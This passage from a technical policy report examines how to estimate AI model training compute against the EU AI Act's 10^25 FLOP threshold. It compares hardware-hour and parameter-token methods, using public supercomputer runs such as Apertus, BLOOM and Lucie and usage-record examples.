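If the tensor cores worked in 45% of cycles and the clock averaged 80% of its maximum, U would be about 36%. In controlled tests, estimates made this way came within two percentage points of the true figure after the researchers corrected for padding, the extra zeros that chips process when a matrix does not divide evenly into blocks. Agreement was weaker across 608 production jobs, where the correlation between the counter-based and software-reported figures was 0.78, partly because some of the software figures were wrong.

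The counter-based figure includes everything the tensor cores did. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and the Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of the total. A centre's figure would include it, along with any test or evaluation that ran in the same job, so it would tend to be higher than the provider's. But it would be measured by the machine's operator, whereas most outside estimates rely on guesswork. A centre would have to collect the counters separately from the scheduler's log and store the results with the job number.

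### Counting operations from the model's size

The architecture-based formula needs no hardware data. For a language model with P parameters trained on D tokens, the Commission gives:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The factor of 6 comes from the two passes in training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the software calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. When a model only generates synthetic data, there is no backward pass, so the factor drops to about 2.

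D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. One model in the Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion and the training compute C is about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP when D is about 17 trillion.

The Commission offers the formula for "some dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. For these, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6×10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 3.6×10^25 and wrongly put the model above the threshold. Parameters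 frozen during fine-tuning also need less compute, about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6.

Long inputs push the other way. Language models compare each token with the others in the same input, a step called attention, and its cost per token grows with the length of the input. Enskat and Wiesner give the usual correction, which adds this to the 6P for each token:

12 × layers × attention heads × head dimension × input length

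For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, whose number of heads times head dimension is 8,192, attention adds about 15% to the estimated operation count with an input of 8,192 tokens and about 245% with 131,072 tokens. The second number is an upper figure because the formula counts comparisons of every token with every other, and efficient software skips many of them. Beam's developers restricted comparisons to tokens from the same document, and *Beam Model Technical Report* puts attention at only about 2% of pre-training operations.

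The Commission's test for when attention compute can be ignored does not help much, because every modern language model passes it, including those for which attention dominates the compute. A model passes if it has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input, which is about 11,000 parameters for an input of 131,072 tokens. In practice, ignoring attention has so far made little difference for pre-training, where most inputs are short. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens for most of its training and 131,000 for about 5% of it. Erben and colleagues compare 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the simple formula for this model with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

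### Reporting both estimates

The Commission lets each provider choose one method. Erben and colleagues had advised requiring both, because a developer who wants to hide compute would then have to falsify two sets of figures consistently. They proposed comparing the geometric mean of the two estimates with the threshold, although the annex to their study uses the harmonic mean. If the hardware-based estimate were 1.12×10^25 FLOP and the architecture-based one 8×10^24, the geometric mean would be 9.5×10^24 and the harmonic mean 9.3×10^24. Both means would be below the threshold, even though the hardware-based estimate is above it.

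It is normal for the two estimates to differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that the provider had broken the rules. If regulators had to pick one method, they would recommend the hardware-based one, because it is simple, works for any training technique, and does not require developers to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset.

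A centre's hours can also test a figure that a provider has calculated from the architecture. Dividing the declared FLOP by what the chips could have done at peak gives the utilisation that the declaration implies. Suppose a provider declares 9×10^24 FLOP for a project with 2 million H100-hours:

9×10^24 ÷ (2,000,000 × 3.56×10^18) ≈ 1.26

A utilisation of 126% is impossible, so either the program used 8-bit arithmetic or some of the training took place elsewhere. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) applies the same check to 119 published models and treats any ratio above 1 or below 10% as an anomaly. Fine-tuned models were a common cause, because their FLOP figures included the original model's training while their hours covered only the fine-tuning. On a public machine, a ratio above 1 could therefore be the first sign that a project started from someone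 else's model.

### A cross-check from energy use

As another way to estimate hours of hardware use, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators infer them from the energy consumed in training, convert them into FLOP, and compare the result with the provider's estimates.

Suppose a provider documents 3,360 megawatt-hours for its accelerators. If each H100 drew an average of 600 watts, the energy corresponds to:

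3,360,000 kWh ÷ 0.6 kW = 5.6 million accelerator-hours

At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 5.6 million H100-hours is almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. If a provider declared only 2 million hours but used 3,360 MWh of metered energy, each chip would have drawn an average of 1,680 watts, more than twice the H100's 700-watt limit. Hours would have to be missing from the declaration, unless the energy figure also covered processors, networking and cooling. A regulator therefore needs to know which equipment the meter covered before comparing the two.

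Checking a provider's compute figure against its energy figure is useless if the provider calculated the energy figure from the compute figure, as the Act sometimes allows, because the two will then always agree. Energy readings from a centre's own sensors do not have this problem.

At a public centre, though, the log already records the hours, and U is the missing term. Power readings can also help a little in estimating U. Enskat and Wiesner found that a chip's power draw rose roughly linearly with its MFU, by about 4.5 watts per percentage point on the A100. If a test program with a known MFU of 40% draws 330 watts per A100, a training job that draws 285 watts on the same chips would have an MFU about ten points lower, at roughly 30%.

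A single line relating power to MFU for all jobs on the A100 gave power predictions that were off by 11% on average. At 330 watts that is about 36 watts, or eight points of MFU, which is too much to tell a U of 22% from one of 38%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size cut the error to around 1%, but a centre would have to learn both from the user. The relationship also broke down when the chip spent its time waiting for memory. With a batch of one, MFU fell below 1.3% while power stayed at about 60% of its level with a batch of 128. All of these tests ran on single GPUs, whereas in a large job chips also wait for one another.

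### The 30% margin and the inputs that use it up

The Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, especially before training ends.

If a provider reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true value could lie between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25, so a provider can in good faith report a figure below the threshold for a model that is above it. Any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 FLOP could belong to a model on either side of the threshold. For H100s at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, this range corresponds to 4.3 to 8 million accelerator-hours.

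The formula is a product, so a 10% error in any term produces a 10% error in the result. Some terms can have much larger errors than others.

| Mistake | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Counting each LUMI die as a full module | Twice too high |
| Using the "with sparsity" peak for dense training | Twice too high |
| Assuming 16-bit arithmetic for an 8-bit run | Half the true figure |
| Applying Beam's steady-state utilisation to all its training steps | 17% too high |
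| Assuming 35% utilisation when the true figure is 20% | 75% too high |
| Assuming 35% utilisation when the true figure is 60% | 42% too low |

An analyst can avoid the mistakes about dies and sparsity by reading the documentation carefully, and can learn the number format by asking the developer. Utilisation is harder because no single guess covers the normal range. An analyst who assumes 35% stays within the margin only if the true figure is between 24.5% and 45.5%, and the values for Beam, EngGPT2 and the average job on Nvidia's clusters are all below that range.

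Developers can also misjudge utilisation. *Thomson* measured it separately for each stage of training on a smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. The resulting compute estimate was about 2.2 times what a flat 30% assumption would give. Much of the difference came from one stage, with a measured utilisation of 85%. That is far above the usual range and close to what busy-time readings often show, so a regulator would want to know exactly what the 85% measures.

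Suppose a centre knows only that a project used 5 million H100-hours. With 16-bit arithmetic at 20% utilisation, the project would have performed 3.6×10^24 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic at 60%, it would have performed 2.1×10^25, six times as much and more than double the threshold. If the job script specified 16-bit arithmetic and the chips' counters averaged 36%, the estimate would be 6.4×10^24 FLOP. If the true figure were 30% higher than that, it would be 8.3×10^24, still below the threshold.

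## How accurate were such estimates for models trained on public machines?

Few projects publish the accelerator-hours, chip type, parameter count and token count needed to calculate both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate for the same model. Four projects on public machines in Switzerland, France and Finland have released all or nearly all of these figures. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, the hardware-based estimates for all four are 1.6 to 7 times the architecture-based ones. For the largest model, Apertus 70B, only the hardware-based estimate exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

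### Two estimates for four models

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with CSCS to train the multilingual model Apertus on the CSCS supercomputer Alps, and released it in September 2025. Its technical report is *Apertus* (2025). The OpenLLM-France consortium trained Lucie 7B in late 2024 on Jean Zay, a French national machine that the computing centre IDRIS operates. Its report is *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, trained the 2022 model BLOOM on an older part of Jean Zay. The hours for BLOOM come from *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023). The smallest model is one of 19 that *Register Always Matters* (2025) describes, all trained on LUMI to compare different kinds of web text.

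| Model | Machine and chip | Accelerator-hours | Parameters | Training tokens | Architecture-based estimate (FLOP) | Hardware-based estimate at 50% (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps, GH200 | about 6 million | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7×10^24 | 1.07×10^25 | 32% |
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, A100 | 1.08 million | 176 billion | about 0.36 trillion | 3.8×10^23 | 6.1×10^23 | 31% |
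| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay, H100 | about 500,000 | 6.7 billion | 3.1 trillion | 1.2×10^23 | 8.9×10^23 | 7% |
| One LUMI model | LUMI, MI250X | 10,752 (per die) | 1.8 billion | 0.1 trillion | 1.1×10^21 | 3.7×10^21 | 15% |

The architecture-based column assumes six operations per parameter per token, except for Apertus, where it uses the more detailed count its developers published. The hardware-based column assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The GPU in a GH200 has the same 16-bit peak as an H100, 989×10^12 FLOP/s, and AMD gives 383×10^12 for a whole MI250X module, or half that for each die.

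BLOOM was trained on 1.6 terabytes of text, an estimated 320 to 400 billion tokens at four to five bytes a token. That range implies utilisation of 28% to 35%.

The last column is the architecture-based estimate divided by the computation the chips could have done at peak speed, so any error in the hours, the token count or the peak speed also affects this ratio. A low value may mean that the chips worked inefficiently or that some of the hours went to something else.

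### Apertus 70B, the run nearest the threshold

Among public runs with published figures, Apertus 70B is probably the closest to 10^25 FLOP. Its report gives around 6 million GPU-hours and 15 trillion tokens for the main run. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) gives "over 6 million GPU hours" over roughly three months. CSCS staff worked on both documents, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

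At 50% utilisation, the hours give:

6,000,000 × 3.56×10^18 × 0.5 ≈ 1.07×10^25 FLOP

The simple architecture-based formula gives:

6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

A provider would have had to notify if it relied on its hours and the Commission's example, but not if it counted operations from the model's size. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7. With 6 million hours, the hours-based estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP at any utilisation above about 47%.

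The developers calculated 6.74×10^24 FLOP using a short program, printed in the report's appendix, that adds up the operations in each part of the model for inputs of 4,096 tokens. Attention accounts for most of the 7% difference from the simple formula's result, since the usual correction for attention in a model of this size is about 8% at that input length.

The report also gives a measured training speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs. At about 4.5×10^11 FLOP per token, each GPU achieved 3.25×10^14 FLOP/s, which is 33% of its peak. This is evidence that 50% was too high for Apertus even when everything was running well. The 33% figure is not fully independent of the 6.74×10^24 figure, because both use the same count of operations per token.

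#### Which hours?

Utilisation is not the only problem with the figure of 6 million GPU-hours. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 15 trillion tokens take about 5.8 million GPU-hours, which leaves almost no allowance for problems during the run. *Apertus* states that the figure excludes time spent loading the model's weights, the slow early phase, failures and downtime. A scheduler's log would include all of this time for as long as the jobs held their nodes.

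The developers estimate that, with a stable set-up and the usual overheads, the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs:

4,096 × 24 × 90 ≈ 8.85 million GPU-hours

This figure is a projection, not a reading from the log, and the number of GPUs in the real run varied between 2,048 and 4,096. But the projection is probably closer than 6 million to what a log for such a run would show.

The published energy figure also supports this. The report estimates that pre-training used about 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 560 watts per GH200 module. Spread over 6 million GPU-hours, that energy would mean 833 watts per module, which is above the 660-watt limit that CSCS sets. At 560 watts, it corresponds to 8.9 million hours, so the energy figure must cover the 90 days including overheads. An outsider who compared the published energy and GPU-hour figures without noticing this would conclude that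 a third of the hours were missing.

The table shows how the choice of hours and the choice of utilisation combine.

| GPU-hours | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 1.07×10^25 |
| 6 million | 33%, from the measured speed | 7.0×10^24 |
| 8.85 million | 50% | 1.58×10^25 |
| 8.85 million | 33% | 1.04×10^25 |
| 8.85 million | 21.4%, averaged over all the hours | 6.7×10^24 |

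The fourth row is the most worrying for anyone who works from usage records, because its inputs are reasonable but its result is 54% too high and falls just above the threshold. The hours are roughly what the centre would log, and the utilisation was measured on the same machine. However, the measured speed applies only to hours in which training went smoothly. The correct average utilisation over the longer period is about 21%, close to the 18% that Beam's developers reported with restarts included.

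#### Where the hours went

Coles and colleagues attribute the uneven speed of the early production runs to several problems. Other users' work on the shared file system slowed the reading of training data. A feature of the GPU driver that moves data between memory types overloaded some processor cores, and a fault in the Linux kernel crashed nodes during long jobs. A bug in a software library that compiles code for the GPUs crashed large jobs almost every time they started. The engineers fixed or worked around each problem, and the speed became steady.

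Crashes also make a program repeat work. The team saved the model's state every 250 training steps, which at the speed and batch size of its 4,096-GPU tests is about every 24 minutes. A crash would waste about 12 minutes of training on average. *Apertus* puts the typical time between failures at a few hours. If that time were four hours, the repeated work would add about 5%. A centre's chip counters would register the FLOP used in repeated steps, but the architecture-based formula leaves them out because it counts only the tokens in the finished run.

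Each job in the main Apertus training run queued the next one, and a Slurm setting allowed only one job with the same name and user to run at a time. The whole chain therefore shared a job name, so an analyst could find the run's jobs in a log and add up their hours without asking the developers which ones belonged to it.

#### How firm is the lower figure?

The case for placing Apertus below the threshold depends on the architecture-based count. Its inputs are unusually easy to check because the developers published the model, the training code and the recipe for the data. Disagreement remains over how to count. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a detailed count of 5.03×10^11 FLOP per token for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of the same size, also with inputs of 4,096 tokens. That is 20% above the simple formula, while the Apertus program's count is only 7% above it. At the higher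 rate, Apertus would come to about 7.5×10^24 FLOP, still a quarter below the threshold.

Fine-tuning on example conversations adds little to the total. The developers used about 4.2 million examples of at most 4,096 tokens each, and one pass through them would take less than 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.1% of the pre-training figure. The Commission's margin allows the true value to be up to 30% higher than the reported one, so if a provider reported 6.7×10^24 FLOP, the true value could be as high as 8.8×10^24. A report of 1.07×10^25 would be outside the margin, because the detailed count is 37% lower.

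#### A trial of 8-bit arithmetic

The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, is a rare test of how much the number format matters. Partway through its training, the team switched most of the matrix multiplications from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The speed rose 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU, although the chip's peak performance is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic. By the simple formula, utilisation fell from about 34% of the 16-bit peak to 21% of the 8-bit peak. An analyst who learned of the switch, doubled the peak and kept the old utilisation would have overstated the compute used after the switch by nearly 60%.

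After about 300 billion tokens, the model's error had grown so much that the team went back to an earlier state and continued in 16-bit. The scheduler's log would still include the roughly 9,500 GPU-hours used for those tokens, a small part of this run, although they contributed nothing to the released model.

### BLOOM and its busy GPUs

BLOOM's figures are older but, in one respect, better documented. Luccioni and colleagues report 1,082,990 GPU-hours and a training time of 118 days, 5 hours and 41 minutes on an average of 384 GPUs. Multiplying the GPUs by the elapsed time gives about 1,090,000 hours, within 1% of the reported total, so the reported hours seem to include interruptions, as a scheduler's log would. BLOOM's implied utilisation of about 31% is therefore an average over the whole period, and is more comparable with the 21% for Apertus over 8.85 million hours than with the 32%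 in the table.

The same study reported that GPU utilisation was "typically very high, nearing 100%". This must be the busy-time measure, because the chips could not have worked near their arithmetic peak on a run of this size. Using 100% in the hardware-based formula would have given an estimate of 1.2×10^24 FLOP, about three times the architecture-based one.

BLOOM's reported energy use can't be used to check its reported GPU hours, because the researchers calculated it from those hours. They explain that they could not track power for the whole run, so they multiplied 1,082,990 hours by 400 watts, the A100's maximum power, to get 433,196 kilowatt-hours.

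### Lucie and the 7% problem

The estimates from GPU-hours and from architecture differ far more for Lucie 7B. The simple formula gives 1.2×10^23 FLOP for its main training phase, while its 500,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation would give 8.9×10^23, about seven times as much. Lucie trained at about 1,700 tokens per second per GPU, a quarter of the rate for Apertus 8B, a slightly larger model trained on equivalent chips.

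Part of the reason may be that the developers split each copy of the model over 16 GPUs, after small tests on older A100s had shown that a balanced split ran fastest. More splitting makes the GPUs spend more time communicating, which matters most for a small model. Lucie was also trained on a new part of the machine. The GPUs may not have been slow for all 500,000 hours, since the rounded total could include hours in which little training took place.

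For a regulator, the main lesson of the Lucie case is that the ratio between hours and declared compute cannot separate inefficient training from hidden training. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* treats an implied utilisation below 10% as an anomaly, so Lucie would be flagged. But a project that used most of its hours to train a second, undeclared model would have the same implied utilisation. A centre would need the chips' counters or the job scripts to tell the two apart.

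Lucie also shows that an architecture-based estimate can be wrong because of its simplest input, the number of training tokens (D). The training dataset contains 2.3 trillion tokens, but the developers repeated some parts of it, and the main phase processed 3.1 trillion. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) describes the 2.3 trillion as the size of the training corpus "after multiple passes". Using that figure as D gives 9.3×10^22 FLOP, just below the Commission's indicative line of 10^23 for general-purpose models. Using 3.1 trillion puts Lucie above the line. The paper classes Lucie as a general-purpose model without systemic risk.

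### LUMI and the two ways to count a GPU

*Register Always Matters* reports 10,752 GPU-hours for each model on LUMI. The training used 16 nodes, each with eight dies, for 84 hours:

16 × 8 × 84 = 10,752

The published figure therefore counts dies. LUMI bills by module, so the project's account would show 5,376 GPU-hours. Treating the published hours as module-hours would give 7.4×10^21 FLOP at 50% utilisation, nearly seven times the architecture-based estimate.

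Such confusion is easy because developers count GPUs differently. *FinGPT* (2023), a report on Finnish language models trained on up to 192 LUMI nodes, describes the machine as having four GPUs per node but adds that a node "can be considered to have 8 GPUs in total". Even with the right unit, an estimate that assumed peak performance would be too high, because the small LUMI model used only about 15% of its chips' peak. An error of a few times has no legal effect at this scale, since 1.1×10^21 FLOP is about a hundredth of the lower threshold.

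### Epoch AI's comparison of 23 models

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, made a larger comparison that was not limited to public machines. It worked out both kinds of estimate for 23 models. Erben and colleagues report in their study for the Joint Research Centre that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and that a regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897.

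R² measures how much of the variation in one set of estimates the other accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. A value of 0.897 means that models with a high hardware-based estimate generally had a high architecture-based one too, but the two estimates for any particular model may not be close. When models differ greatly in size, a method can rank them almost correctly and still be wrong by a factor of two for many of them.

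The standard deviation is more informative near a threshold. One standard deviation above the average is a factor of about 2.1, which fits Erben and colleagues' view that a difference of up to a factor of two is normal. Apertus and BLOOM, at about 1.6 with an assumed 50%, are therefore ordinary. The small LUMI model, at 3.4, is nearly three standard deviations above the average, and Lucie is far outside the range.

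Erben and colleagues use the comparison to argue for reporting the geometric mean, which they say cuts the average difference from 1.4 to about 1.18. This follows from the arithmetic, because if one estimate is 1.4 times the other, their geometric mean differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18. The mean would be more accurate only if the true value lay between the two estimates, and for Apertus it probably lies at the lower end. The geometric mean of 6.74×10^24 and 1.07×10^25 is 8.5×10^24, which is below the threshold. If the centre supplied 8.85 million hours instead of 6 million, the mean would rise to 1.03×10^25, above the threshold. It would then be about 50% higher than the detailed count and would impose the duty to notify on a model whose detailed count is below the threshold.

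They also use the figure of 1.18 to justify a proposal that providers could leave out training techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, because an error of roughly 20% remains after averaging. If the real disagreement is often larger than that, as it was for all four public models at 50% utilisation, a 20% omission would be small compared with the other uncertainties. A provider just under 10^25 FLOP could still use the omission to stay below that level.

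### The final run and the rest of the project

The hours given so far for each project cover only one training run. A centre's usage record for a project also includes tests, failed attempts, smaller models and evaluation. Three of the projects published enough to compare the hours for the run with the project's total.

| Project | Largest single run | Whole project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B | about 500,000 H100-hours | 574,564 H100-hours | 1.15 |
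| BLOOM | 37% of computing emissions | 100% | 2.7 |
| LUMI web-text study | 10,752 GPU-hours (dies) | about 205,000 | 19 |

The Lucie total comes from Léobet and colleagues, one of whom works at IDRIS, and its precision suggests that they took it from the centre's accounts. It covers the campaign from data preparation to validation. Two short phases followed the main run, one to make the model handle longer inputs and one on high-quality data, each of about 5 billion tokens. Together they add only 0.3% to the tokens, so they explain little of the extra 75,000 hours. Trials of different data mixes before the last phase explain some more. The total counts only H100 hours, so it leaves out the many early speed tests that the developers ran on A100s.

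*BLOOM* (2022), the BigScience workshop's own paper, attributes about 37% of the emissions from the project's computing on Jean Zay to the final run, and the remaining 63% to smaller models, evaluation and other processes. Because the computing was done on one machine with one electricity supply, emissions should be roughly proportional to GPU-hours. If they were, the project used about 2.9 million A100-hours. At the final run's utilisation, that would be about 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.8×10^23 for the final model.

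The LUMI study is an extreme case, because its purpose was to compare models of the same size. Its 19 models each took the same number of hours, and evaluating them took only about 300 more. A regulator who estimated chip utilisation from the project's total hours and one model's parameters and tokens would wrongly conclude that the chips had been almost idle.

These ratios agree with other evidence. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites a 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues in which the runs that led up to a final model made up at least half of the total footprint, a ratio of two or more. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments from a model's training compute because they think such experiments advance the field more than any one model. For a centre that sees only the project's balance, a factor of two or three is as large as the whole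 uncertainty in utilisation.

A project's recorded hours can also understate the computation used to train a model. *FinGPT* describes how its developers continued BLOOM's pre-training on LUMI to produce a model called BLUUMI. LUMI's records cover only the added training. The million GPU-hours used to train BLOOM are in the records of Jean Zay, in another country and under another project.

### What four volunteers can show

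All four projects are openly documented research efforts, and three of them (Apertus, Lucie and BLOOM) have papers co-written by staff of the centre that ran the machine. A company that trains a commercial model at an AI factory has less reason to publish the hours it used, and may have better engineers or a more tightly managed set-up. The sample also covers only three machines, and utilisation could be different on Leonardo in Italy or MareNostrum 5 in Spain. Four values that range from 7% to 32% do not establish a typical utilisation for public machines.

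None of the four models has a true figure to compare the estimates with. Measuring accuracy properly would require the scheduler's hours, the chips' counter readings and the developer's operation count for the same run. The utilisation figures here come from dividing one estimate by the other, and only Apertus has a measured speed to compare with the result.

The sample includes a model, trained at a public centre, that a standard assumption about utilisation places on the wrong side of the threshold. Model size alone did not determine utilisation in this sample. The two largest models had the highest implied utilisation, but Apertus 8B, at 34%, matched the much larger Apertus model.

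All four runs are below 10^25 FLOP, so they are not direct evidence about models above it, but they can be used to estimate how much machine time reaching it would take. The H100 part of Jean Zay delivers about 11.4 million GPU-hours a year, according to Léobet and colleagues. A project that matched Apertus's 32% would need about 8.9 million of them to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 78% of a year's supply. At Lucie's 7%, it would need the whole partition for three and a half years.

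## Can the records show how much compute went into one model?

The AI Act's threshold applies to a model, but a centre charges hours to a project. A project can train several models, and one model can use hours from several projects, centres and commercial clouds. To estimate a model's cumulative training compute from usage records, an analyst must decide which project hours went into it and add any computing done elsewhere. Erben and colleagues see this as a weakness of every hardware-based estimate, because the total covers everything the chips did without separating different kinds of work.

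### What counts as training compute

The total for a model covers its whole life, which the European Commission says begins with the large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by someone acting for it, counts as part of the same model, even after release. If a team gets a new allocation a year later to fine-tune an updated version, the centre opens a new account, but the hours still count towards the model's existing total.

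The rules cover several activities besides pre-training. Developers may improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and receives scores for them, often from a separate reward model. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Developers also merge the weights (parameters) of several models into one.

| Activity | Does it count? | Can a usage record identify it? |
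|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the released model | Yes | Usually, as a long chain of large jobs |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Partly, since work on abandoned versions looks the same |
| Generating training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes | Only from job names or scripts |
| Training weights that the developer later merges or builds on | Yes | Only if it happened at the same centre and a script names the saved model |
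| Generating data that is publicly accessible | No | No, because publication happens elsewhere |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for harmful behaviour | No | Only from job names or scripts |
| Exploratory runs and failed data experiments | No | Partly, since most are small |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No, it looks like pre-training |
| Training a reward model | No | Only from job names or scripts |
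| Recomputing intermediate results (activations) to save memory | No | No, it happens inside training jobs |

Synthetic data is the one case where usage records have a clear advantage over the developer's files. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the provider must count the compute for all 100. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion end up in the training data:

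2 × 70×10^9 × 10×10^12 = 1.4×10^24 FLOP

An estimate based on the finished dataset would be a tenth of that. The scheduler's log includes the hours spent on every token, including those later discarded. But it does not show whether the developer published the data, and if the data are public, none of those hours count.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, even if the data is private. They compared such data to an ordinary dataset, and argued that a rule should not treat companies that generate data themselves differently from those that buy it. They acknowledged that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recitals.

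When a developer distils a teacher model into a student, the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data counts towards the student's total under the rule on synthetic data, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. A centre might find both kinds of job in one account under the same model name.

The chips' own counters include recomputation. A program that recomputes all of a model's activations repeats the whole forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A centre that relied on the counters could overstate the countable compute by up to a third.

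### Sorting one project's hours

The invented project below used 10 million H100-hours at a single centre, on nodes with four accelerators each, to develop one released model. Its split of GPU time between large and small jobs is realistic. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a cluster serving a single language-model project, jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of the GPU time. In the invented project, such jobs used 72%.

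| Job name | Nodes per job | Accelerator-hours | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrain_v3 | 512 | 5.8 million | Counted |
| sft, rl (fine-tuning) | 32 | 0.5 million | Counted |
| pretrain_v2 | 512 | 0.9 million | Unclear |
| gen | 1 | 0.9 million | Unclear |
| test, run2, job_final | 1–4 | 0.7 million | Unclear |
| sweep (trial settings) | 1–8 | 0.6 million | Excluded |
| eval | 1 | 0.4 million | Excluded |
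| reward | 8 | 0.2 million | Excluded |

The user cancelled pretrain_v2 after 18 day-long jobs. Its hours count if pretrain_v3 started from its saved weights, but not if the team abandoned the run and kept only the lessons. The launch command in the scheduler's log might show which happened, because it often includes the location of the saved model that the program loads. The job's final status would not, because users routinely cancel jobs. On the *SAKURAONE* cluster, user-cancelled jobs used most of the GPU time and failed jobs only 0.3%.

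The "gen" jobs count if they produced private training data for this model. The jobs with meaningless names could be anything.

Suppose every job used 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation. The counted hours alone, and then the counted and unclear hours together, give:

6.3 million × 3.56×10^18 × 0.35 ≈ 7.9×10^24 FLOP

8.8 million × 3.56×10^18 × 0.35 ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

The higher figure is 40% above the lower one, and the threshold lies between them. Both figures use the same log and the same utilisation, so the difference comes only from sorting, yet it is larger than the 30% error the Commission allows for the whole estimate. An analyst who used the project's full 10 million hours would get 1.25×10^25 FLOP.

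Applying one utilisation figure to every job is doubtful, because chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting for memory. At 10% utilisation, the "gen" jobs would contribute 3.2×10^23 FLOP instead of 1.1×10^24, and the top of the range would fall to about 1.02×10^25.

The sorting also depends on the job names being accurate. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could label fine-tuning jobs "eval" and remove half a million hours from the counted total.

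### Compute that the centre never sees

Teams use more than one machine for ordinary reasons, such as running out of allocated hours or needing different chips. Suppose a team pre-trains a model with 5 million H100-hours at a public centre, then rents 3.5 million from a commercial cloud for reinforcement learning and data generation. At 35% utilisation, the centre supplies 6.2×10^24 FLOP and the cloud 4.4×10^24. The total of about 1.06×10^25 is above the 10^25 threshold, but neither host's records show a figure near it. Erben and colleagues warn that a provider with a strong enough incentive could split its training on purpose.

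Each centre assigns its own project labels, so "p0417" at one centre has no connection with the same label at another. Someone would have to match the accounts by the people, the organisation or the model involved.

Much more of a model's compute can be done elsewhere than at the centre. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. If a team generated such games on a private cloud and updated the model at a public centre, the centre's log would cover about 0.2% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case and not a general-purpose model, but language models also generate their own training material during reinforcement learning. About 20% of the compute for the language model DeepSeek-R1 went into the stages after pre-training.

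A developer can also buy synthetic data from a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model on the seller's machines. The forward passes that generate the data still count if the data stay private. Only the seller knows how many chips it used, and often only the seller knows the model's size, so the developer has to guess the compute.

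Training that starts from an existing model leaves a similar gap, as in LUMI's records for BLUUMI. Under the Commission's guidelines, the new model's total includes the compute used to produce any weights that the developer merges or starts from. Erben and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule that counts only the compute of the largest constituent model. They conceded that a developer could exploit it by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

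### When modifying someone else's model triggers notification

The Commission set its threshold for modified models at a third of the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would have treated modifications of large and small models unequally.

The table converts the test into H100-hours at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

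| Original model | One third of its compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Result of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, compute unknown | 3.3×10^22 | 27,000 | Becomes a provider, no notification |
| Designated as having systemic risk, trained with 3×10^24 FLOP | 1.0×10^24 | 0.8 million | Must notify |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 | 2.7 million | Must notify |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 1.3×10^25 | 10.2 million | Must notify |

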